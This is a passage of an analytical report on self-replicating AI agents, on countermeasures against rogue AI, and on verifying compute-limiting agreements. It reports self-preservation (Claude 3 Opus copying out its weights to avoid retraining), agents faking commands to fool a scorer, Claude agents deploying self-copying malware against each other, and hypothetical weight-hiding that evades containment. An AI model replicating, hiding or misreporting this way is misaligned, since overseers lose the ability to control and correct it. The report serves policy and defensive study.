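| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 2 |

Air and colleagues found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt takes an hour and each copy makes one attempt at a time, then to keep the copies from multiplying, defenders must remove each one within four hours if 33% of attempts succeed, or within 17 hours if 6% do. Both deadlines are far shorter than the median time companies take to detect an intruder, which Air and colleagues cite as ten days. In ten days a copy could make 240 attempts, enough for the copies to multiply even if only one attempt in 200 succeeded.

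These deadlines assume that a suitable target is always available. Suppose instead that only one in 100 of the machines an agent attacks has both a GPU and a flaw the agent can exploit. A 33% success rate then becomes 0.33%, and a copy needs just over 300 attempts, or almost 13 days at an hour each. An agent could probably rule out many unsuitable machines in much less than an hour, so the delay would be shorter. Still, the supply of suitable targets can matter more than an agent's skill against an easy target.

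Palisade's public simulator assumes the opposite, an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve simulated hours, which the researchers call an upper limit. Sixteen rounds of 45 minutes would produce about that many if every copy succeeded 81% of the time. But copies running the larger Qwen model succeeded only 19% of the time. If one Opus agent kept making Qwen copies at the 81% rate and those copies replicated at the 19% rate, sixteen rounds would produce about 65.

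Guan's worm spread much more slowly than Code Red. It took about five days to reach half of the network. At first it spread at a roughly steady three machines a day, whereas Code Red initially grew exponentially, doubling in well under an hour. Guan's worm needed hundreds of model calls per target to explore the machine and plan an attack. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders more time than a conventional worm does, but they expect the advantage to shrink as models and hardware become faster.

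### Attacks that change with the target

A conventional worm contains a fixed set of attacks, so owners can protect their machines by fixing the flaws it uses. Guan's worm generated an attack for each machine, and many of the weaknesses were bad settings or reused passwords, which no software update would fix everywhere.

The worm could also use flaws that were not in its model's training data. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the training data ended, and gave the worm published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Someone running such a worm could therefore keep giving it information about new flaws without rewriting the program. Owners would have to install patches within days, and many take far longer. WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had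 fixed months earlier.

Even an adaptive worm needs a weakness to exploit. Suppose each machine has three weaknesses. Fixing one of them on every machine stops a conventional worm that depends on it, but an adaptive worm can still use the other two. Stopping the adaptive worm requires fixing all three, which takes more repair work. The experiment provides no estimate of how well the adaptive worm would spread on a network where only a few machines have any weakness.

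AI can also help with repairs. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders adapt the same kind of agent to search their own networks for weaknesses, and they call for faster automatic testing of patches. Defenders have an advantage because they can inspect their own systems openly and with full access. But patches against Code Red and Conficker already existed, and owners did not install them. Finding flaws faster helps those owners only if the patches are also installed automatically.

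Defenders can also limit the worm without knowing how it attacks. A company can divide its network so that each machine reaches only a few others, or it can verify identity again for every connection. Both measures reduce the number of targets each copy can reach, whether the worm is fixed or adaptive.

### Controllers and computing power

Guan and colleagues argue that their worm has no single point whose removal would stop it, but it does depend on the machines that run its model. Only machines with GPUs can do this, so copies of the worm on other machines send their queries to them. Five of the 33 machines in the test network ran the model. If defenders disabled all five, along with any computer the attacker was using to run the model, the remaining copies could not plan new attacks.

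Each of Palisade's copies had the full model, so none depended on the others. But each needed a machine with a suitable GPU, and few servers open to the internet have one.

Air and colleagues think that the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding a vulnerable server with a suitable GPU. They expect this obstacle to shrink because capable models are getting smaller and more organisations are buying GPUs. According to CAISI, the open model GLM-5.2 has hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. But a model needs more than hacking skill to copy itself, and fewer machines can hold a larger model.

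La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers explored a way around the shortage of GPUs in October 2026. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across fifteen Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. If an attack on one target needed 300 such answers, it would occupy all fifteen boxes for almost nine days.

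The researchers tested copying separately, on eight simulated Android devices that required no login. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open model they tested did so. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, in The Straits Times, reports that models under 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. So the models that fit on cheap devices cannot yet replicate reliably, even in an easy test.

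Anthropic expects small models to reach the required ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The company sells access to hosted models that compete with open ones, which is a reason to want independent tests of this forecast. There are enough badly secured devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that one botnet, Kimwolf, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. Anthropic's researchers imagine that the result could be a slow "digital slime mold" that lives on such hardware. It would be hard to remove but would have little computing power for anything else.

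### Why copies are noticeable

Conventional malware is often a few megabytes or less. The weights of the larger model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, tens of thousands of times as much. Sending them takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert named Watkins makes the same point about the most powerful models: "Replicating a full LLM is not like copying a small worm across a network." (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of model these agents use.)

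A transfer of that size or a GPU that suddenly starts working at night should stand out on many company networks. O'Reilly compared an intruder who sends 100 gigabytes to every new machine to someone swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. Air and colleagues list other signs, such as new programs for running models and attempts to scan the network.

They also explain why defenders might miss these signs. Organisations that work with AI routinely move large model files and run them on GPUs, and those are the organisations with the hardware that a copy needs. The agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy a little differently. In some runs an agent left the original weights where they were and downloaded a fresh set from Hugging Face, which looks even more like normal work. (If many copies did this, the download site could become a choke point.)

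Guan's worm was easier to spot than a criminal's would be. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide it, and it produced regular patterns that ordinary monitoring tools could look for. An attacker could direct the same model to conceal its activity. Neither experiment included defenders, so neither measured how quickly a competent security team would notice the copies or what the agents would do once the team began removing them.

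### Replication without human instructions

In both experiments, people told the agents to spread. In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described a different danger called "rogue replication". Air and colleagues summarise it as a scenario in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. It requires agents that can replicate and also try to.

The evidence that AI agents could copy themselves onto other machines has grown stronger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers eleven tasks that simplify the steps an agent would need, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of its attempts. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in over 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing copies and keeping access to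 the machines. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

Palisade's results suggest that installing copies has since become less of an obstacle, at least on undefended machines. Keeping them running is still an obstacle. An agent that legally rents computers doesn't have to search for vulnerable ones, but it has to pay rent and needs an account that the cloud company can close. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for hardware able to run Qwen3.6-27B, one copy costs about $9,000 to $18,000 a year.

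There is less evidence that agents would try to replicate without being told to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's finding that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts. Researchers have provoked attempts in artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%.

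An Anthropic experiment reported in August 2026 is closer to ordinary work. The company gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting tasks on the same software. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the agents used self-copying malware against one another. Unlike METR's scenario, this does not require an agent to copy its own model. But it suggests that a conflict over an ordinary task can lead to self-copying software even when no person has built a worm.

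AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules than they once did. Anthropic's policy originally treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

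A person can order an agent to spread, so the third premise does not depend on agents wanting to survive. Watkins considers even such an order less likely in the near term than criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack, with people still choosing the targets.

### Agents that people want to run

The biggest difference between agents and worms is that most agents do not spread, and their operators want them running. The bank's mail agent from the earlier example stays on the bank's systems, and OpenClaw's users chose to install it. The number of such agents depends on how useful people find them, so the threshold for a worm's spread, one new copy per existing copy, does not apply.

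Agents can therefore act in large numbers without copying themselves. OpenAI had launched every agent that attacked Hugging Face. A single agent can also do serious damage, as when one deleted PocketOS's database. The third premise's claim about serious harm can therefore hold even if self-replication never works outside a laboratory. When agents have not copied themselves, though, the operator usually knows where they are running and can stop them.

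Cleaning up after AI agents also requires judgement. Defenders who find Code Red on a machine know it should not be there. An open-weight model, however, might be running because the owner installed it, an employee installed it without permission, or an escaped agent copied it there. The file is the same in all three cases, so defenders have to find out who started the program and what it is doing.

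Suppose 100,000 authorised copies of a model and 100 escaped copies are running, and a detector flags 99% of the escaped copies and 1% of the authorised ones. It produces about 1,100 alarms, of which only 99 are real. Removing every flagged copy would shut down about ten authorised copies for each escaped one. Checking every alarm first would slow containment.

Operators who want an agent can make it easier to contain. A bank that depends on its mail agent has a reason to monitor it, install updates and fix faults, and will probably answer when a security team calls.

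But the same operator may resist an order to shut the agent off, since the bank's customers would go without replies. Past clean-up campaigns are therefore a limited guide to how operators of agents would behave. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic's researchers cite a study in which an internet provider quarantined customers whose devices were infected with the Mirai botnet. Within 14 days, 92% of the infections were gone, compared with 74% when customers were not notified. Those customers had good reason to cooperate, because Mirai did nothing for them. An operator who values an agent might respond to a quarantine by moving it to another provider.

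## Emergency measures against agents that have already spread

Quarantines and removal commands usually reach one provider's customers or one country's machines at a time. If escaped agents were running in many countries and threatening lives, a government might want a measure that worked everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three such measures: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics on the ground, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent after the rogue one. Vermeer looked for measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

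In his extreme scenario, an AI is spreading around the world, can keep going without human maintainers, and poses an imminent threat to human life on a large scale. This goes well beyond anything researchers have demonstrated, because the agents that copied themselves in the 2026 experiments all ran on hardware that people powered and repaired.

### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre at its strongest. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it.

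Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would receive about 50 volts. Large data centres, which would be the main targets, may have especially good shielding. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

One explosion produces a field near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere also needs time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long.

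The pulse could wreck power grids over a much wider area. This might hurt the AI, but it would also deprive people of the electricity, computers and communications they need to fight it. An AI with shielded machines or backups might recover first. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable, and notes that authorities who knew which data centres to target could instead cut the power to those sites.

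### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. One way to shut down the internet is to interfere with routing. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and if the largest carriers all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.

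The domain name system, which translates names into numeric addresses, is an easier target. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other servers keep copies of the root records. An AI that had saved the numeric addresses it needed would not have to look up names.

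A government could also try to physically disconnect cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

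A partial shutdown would hinder copying more than coordination. At 10 megabits per second, an agent would need about 26 hours to send the 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's tests, but a short message would still arrive almost immediately. Copies that already had the model could keep working even if completely cut off.

An internet shutdown would also cut off the defenders. Police removed Emotet by having infected machines download a file, which they could not have done during a shutdown. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial systems depend on the internet, so a long shutdown would do great harm even if it slowed the AI.

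### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread to the computers the rogue AI runs on and use up their processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove the rogue copies, as Reaper did with Creeper on the Arpanet, though the rogue AI could adapt.

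Both tools would have to break into computers, including any that the rogue AI had secured against them. A hunter/killer AI might also need so much independence that its makers could lose control of it. But it could use entire data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Digital vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

The vermin would also slow the legitimate work of every computer they reached, and removing them could require another clean-up campaign. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other measures, but still highly speculative. He suggests using them before any internet shutdown, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort.

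Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread around the world, which makes preventing such a crisis especially important. He also recommends that countries coordinate in advance on quick local and national responses, which could do less damage and have a better chance of success than one country acting alone across the world.

### Whom to blame

A RAND exercise shows how much a government's response could depend on who it thinks is responsible. The exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), took four groups through the same two-hour scenario, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND and other organisations.

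In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were still spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while getting its close cooperation.

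This is why attribution has to come before any containment measure that depends on the cause or on other countries' help. A wrong guess could rule out the right response. But some steps make sense whoever is responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Participants called these "no-regret" options.

The exercise cannot show which responses would work, because the researchers had written the second half in advance. All the participants played American officials, so it also provides no evidence of how China would have reacted to a request for help.

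Attributing an attack involves finding out which machines it came from, who was running the software, and whether they intended it. Knowing where the AI model was made doesn't answer these questions. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes an attack on South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked the American tool Claude Code where to sell it. These details don't show that the Chinese government was involved.

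Reliable attribution can also take time. OpenAI had its own agents' records, but it linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in only a week after the attack ended. Agents can also leave misleading records. *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an article in the opinion newsletter AND Magazine, reports that investigators found agents had pretended to run one command while running another in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but false records could mislead human investigators too.

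### When to act, and how far to go

Before anyone can attribute an attack, someone has to notice it and decide it is serious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies had no common way to recognise a loss of control. Detection relied mainly on developers' own testing and monitoring, which can miss open models that other people have modified.

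There were also no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. A year later, when OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert before the Hugging Face attack, they had to judge for themselves how serious it was, and they let the test continue. Somani and colleagues also warned that firewalls and malware detection might not be enough, and that containment could fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

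*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of incident, each with its own responses. The framework covers only potentially catastrophic incidents and distinguishes an AI that deliberately resists human control from an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene.

| Class | Effect of the response on infrastructure | If an AI is resisting control | If the cause is accidental |
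|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little; at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, human approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response | Emergency shutdown orders, division of national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

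For accidents, Gruetzemacher mostly recommends circuit breakers, which stop activity quickly and are easy to reset, like the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. Against an AI that resists control, officials would authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

The paper suggests using a class of measures when an incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage the measures would cause. But the alarm may be false, or the measures may fail. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, s the chance that the measure stops it, H the further harm it would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. On average, acting is worthwhile only if

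psH > C

If p is 50% and s is 20%, the harm prevented would have to be more than ten times the cost. Better attribution makes p more certain, and better containment tools raise s. Vermeer's doubts about the global measures suggest that s is low for all of them, so they would be worth using only against an enormous threat.

Responders also have to remove the AI before they lift the restrictions, or it may start again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions are relaxed. Gruetzemacher therefore considers hunter/killer AI more useful for clean-up than for initial containment.

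The framework does not cover detection or verification, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that it doesn't explain how responders would tell a deliberate incident from an accident. Officials who can't tell the two apart would not know which column of the table to use.

### Narrower steps and foreign help

Most real incidents so far have needed only the mildest measures. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the institute ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found unsanctioned internet activity in 10 of 122 runs, but no resulting real-world harm. It could act quickly because it controlled the machines and needed no one else's permission.

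Cancelling an agent's credentials or suspending its cloud account also does much less damage than shutting down the internet. But the agent may have other credentials, or an account with another company. Stopping a chain of copies like the one in Palisade's test would require companies or authorities in four countries to respond within hours.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power to a data centre both quickly and lawfully if the companies refused to help. Officials would also have to find the right building. Cutting its grid connection might not shut it down, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost theirs.

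The table compares these steps with the global measures from the point of view of the United States.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | Need for foreign cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a network | Its operator | Only for networks abroad |
| Cancel credentials | The service that issued them | Only for foreign services |
| Suspend cloud accounts | The cloud company | Only for foreign companies |
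| Cut power to a data centre | Its owner or electricity supplier | Only for data centres abroad |
| Withdraw internet routes | The largest carriers | Essential, because most are probably abroad |
| Shut down the root name servers | Their 12 operators | Three operators are based abroad |
| Disconnect exchange points and cables | Owners at hundreds of sites | Nearly every country |
| Nuclear pulse | US military | None to launch, but other nuclear states must not mistake it for an attack |
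| AI sent after the rogue AI | The government that releases it | None to launch, but it would run on foreign machines without permission |

A narrow step therefore needs little foreign help while an agent stays in one country, but more as the agent spreads to others. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted the United States to set up a back channel with China about rogue AI before a crisis. They also wanted communications that would still work if agents had compromised the normal networks.

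### Is it too early to plan?

The case for waiting is that nobody has seen an AI agent spread uncontrollably outside a laboratory, and plans for an imagined crisis may not fit a real one. Planning could also encourage governments to use powers they do not need. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that fear of AI could normalise emergency powers before there is an emergency. Many US state laws define a disaster broadly and let the governor suspend regulations or take private property.

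The Cato Institute proposes limiting emergency powers in advance, with objective triggers and restrictions on their scope and duration. It points out that several states limited their governors' emergency powers only after governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a reason to plan carefully rather than wait.

Governments may also be unable to choose when they face the problem. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, observe that events often force national security leaders to change their priorities, as the September 11 attacks did. According to Ya Libnan, many people in the AI industry expect a major incident within six to twelve months. They could be wrong, and OpenAI says the scenarios in its exercises are not inevitable.

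Other critics think planning is pointless because no safeguard could stop an AI far more intelligent than people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that the limits of computation and physics would apply even to such an AI. Gruetzemacher suggests safeguards that rely on these limits, such as a physical off switch that no software can override at a power plant.

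The objection is stronger against some measures than others. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures that help avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. Backup systems, emergency contacts and a tested procedure for isolating a data centre fit that description, since they would also help against an ordinary cyberattack. Hunter/killer AI does not fit it, because developers would have to build a program that breaks into computers and spreads. An accident with that program could cause the kind of emergency it was meant to end.

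## What an enforcement body would have to observe

The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument is that no authority can make every operator and every state comply. An authority has to find out who is breaking a rule before it can enforce it against them. How hard that is depends mostly on what the rule covers.

| What the rule covers | Who could break it | Physical trace | Possible inspection |
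|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | A few large companies and states | Thousands of specialised chips running for months | Count the chips and check their work |
| Releasing weights | Anyone who holds a copy | A download page, or nothing if the copy changes hands privately | Search download sites; guard the computers that hold the weights |
| Running a large AI service | Cloud and hosting companies and their biggest customers | Data centres, power use and customer accounts | Examine records and samples of the work |
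| Running any agent | Potentially millions of operators | One GPU, or only requests to a hosted model | Search every computer or screen every session |

Verification generally gets harder down the table, because more people could break the rule and each leaves a smaller trace. A public release of weights is easy to notice, but by then other people have copies. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore proposed monitoring the training of dangerous models, before there is anything to copy. Much of the later research has the same focus. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future work.

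*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models came from the computations their developers describe, and that those models meet the rules. They also have to account for all the computing power in known data centres and check that there are no hidden ones. A well-informed cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. If inspectors catch 99% of violations in known data centres but only 20% of those in hidden ones, the cheat will build a hidden data centre and have an 80% chance of escaping detection.

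### Counting and locating chips

The supply chain for advanced AI chips runs through only a few companies, which makes it a choke point. An enforcement body could require manufacturers to record every chip they make and sellers to report every buyer. Inspectors could then compare those records with the chips they find in data centres.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors can check where chips are. They can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but it requires access to the building.

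The second method estimates remotely how far away a chip could be, by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal can't have come from more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. If someone extracts the key and puts it in a device nearer the server, the chip will appear to be where the device is.

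Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Shavit estimated in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands of these, many without the security features that monitoring would need. If ten million chips existed and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would still be enough for a very large training run.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that includes the search for old chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Scher and Thiergart's study. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using supply records, power consumption, tips from insiders and inspections on demand.

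The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that, among open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit and gpt-oss-120B about five times. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to gather more than 16 H100s (a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia) or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

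### Checking what the chips are doing

Locating a chip does not show what it is computing. As Shavit notes, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime. Shavit's proposal for telling them apart has three steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
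3. Inspectors choose chips at random, match their snapshots to a transcript, and repeat parts of the training to check that it produces the same weights.

A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden one. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run used 1,000 of them. Inspecting 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 1,000. But if somebody used only eight chips to run agents, the same inspection would have about a 2% chance of finding one of them. Inspectors would need to check more than 31,000 chips to raise that chance to 95%. A short job might also finish between snapshots, and a snapshot of a permitted model would not show what an agent had done with it.

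Inspectors who rerun a rival country's AI training could learn its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to check the data without revealing them to inspectors. While the original computation runs, the data centre produces a hash of the data, a short code that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if they were changed. Later, the developer enters the data into a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data match the hash, tests them against the rules and releases only the result.

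Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They rate agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable, even after those five years.

Inspectors could also attach devices called network taps to the cables between chips, which works with chips already in use. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes hashing the traffic as it passes and then auditing random samples. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. It is also the violation that matters most with agents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) gives a detailed design for capturing a data centre's traffic but does not cover undeclared chips.

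Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler control that does not require inspectors to see any code. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside world. The slow connection could carry text answers but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together, so it would hinder a secret training run spread over many sites. Agents could still work normally, because they mostly send and receive text.

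### Cloud records, sensors and staff

Cloud companies have records of who rents their chips, how many and for how long. An enforcement body could require them to report every customer who rents more than a set amount. It would also have to add up each customer's rentals across companies, because a customer could stay under the limit at each one. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a global monitoring network that would combine patterns in cloud use with power-grid data, chip-export records and information that companies volunteer.

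Such records could show that a customer rented 5,000 chips for three months, but not what the chips computed. A customer who rents one GPU to run an agent looks like any other small customer, and an operator with a GPU at home does not appear in the records.

Sensors inside a data centre can measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors can then estimate how much computing took place and compare it with what the owner declared. If the estimate is accurate to within 1%, the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips could hide the work of about 100. A leading model needs more chips than that, but each of the 100 could run a copy of a small model.

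Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work, which need little new technology. Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a violation. If 500 employees know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If five people know, it is about 5%. Whistleblowing is therefore more likely to expose a large secret training project, which would need many skilled staff, than a dangerous agent, which a few people or even one can run.

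The table compares what these proposals could and could not observe.

| Proposal | What inspectors could detect | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Large training runs on tracked data-centre chips | Small runs, untracked or consumer chips, and the use of copied weights |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips that leave a declared site; large training runs at known sites | Copies of a model running outside secured data centres |
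| Baker and colleagues | Training or services that use thousands of chips for months | Most small-scale use, though chip features and network taps might reveal some |
| Harack and colleagues | Breaches of rules on data-centre computing, after years of preparation | Most uses of AI in weapons and other mobile devices; consumer GPUs, unless the rules cover them |
| Scher and colleagues | Concentrations of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, banned training and banned research | Agents that run existing models on a few chips |

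### Tests in 2026

Engineers have begun to test parts of these systems. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. These exchanges rely on hardware that supports secret computation, such as recent Nvidia chips with a "confidential computing" feature. Harack thinks this hardware is good enough for commercial models but doubts it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

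Two companies are testing equipment on working data-centre chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that uses network taps and repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat the monitoring equipment without showing Lucid the test plan in advance, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

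Lucid's test uses 16 chips, the same number that MIRI's treaty would let people keep without monitoring. Success would show that the equipment can survive an attack by experts, but not that inspectors could use it on thousands of chips in a country that wants to deceive them.

### Small models, scattered training and cheaper computing

Chip monitoring would not have prevented either of the 2026 experiments with self-copying agents. The agents in both spread using published models that run on a single GPU, so neither team had to train its own.

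Scher and colleagues recognise this limit. If someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, they say, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. The self-copying agents of 2026 are far from that level. But each time developers publish a more dangerous open-weight model before the treaty takes effect, the treaty becomes less useful.

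Training can also move out of large data centres. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could combine sites of about 5,000 chips each for a large training run.

Much smaller sites could break the treaty's limits. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the 10^22 limit in about 18 days and the 10^24 limit in about five years. Five rooms with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 in one year if they worked together perfectly. If slow connections wasted half the computing power, it would take ten rooms, with about $5 million worth of chips in total. If the 16-chip limit applied to each site separately, none of these rooms would break it.

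The computing needed to reach a given ability is also falling as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 chips in a single room could then train the model in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

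The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They suggest using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the restriction failed, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do.

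### Identifiers and registries for agents

An enforcement body could ask operators to register their agents instead of looking for hardware. An operator would apply to an issuer, which would check the operator's identity and enter a public key for the agent in a registry. The agent would sign its messages with the matching secret key. A website could then use the registry to confirm the signature and see who is responsible for the agent. If the agent misbehaved, the issuer could cancel the registration, and any website that checked the registry would turn the agent away.

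A valid signature proves that whoever holds the secret key signed the message, and that the issuer linked the key to a named operator. It does not prove which model the agent uses or that the agent is following its operator's instructions. An intruder who steals the key can impersonate the registered agent.

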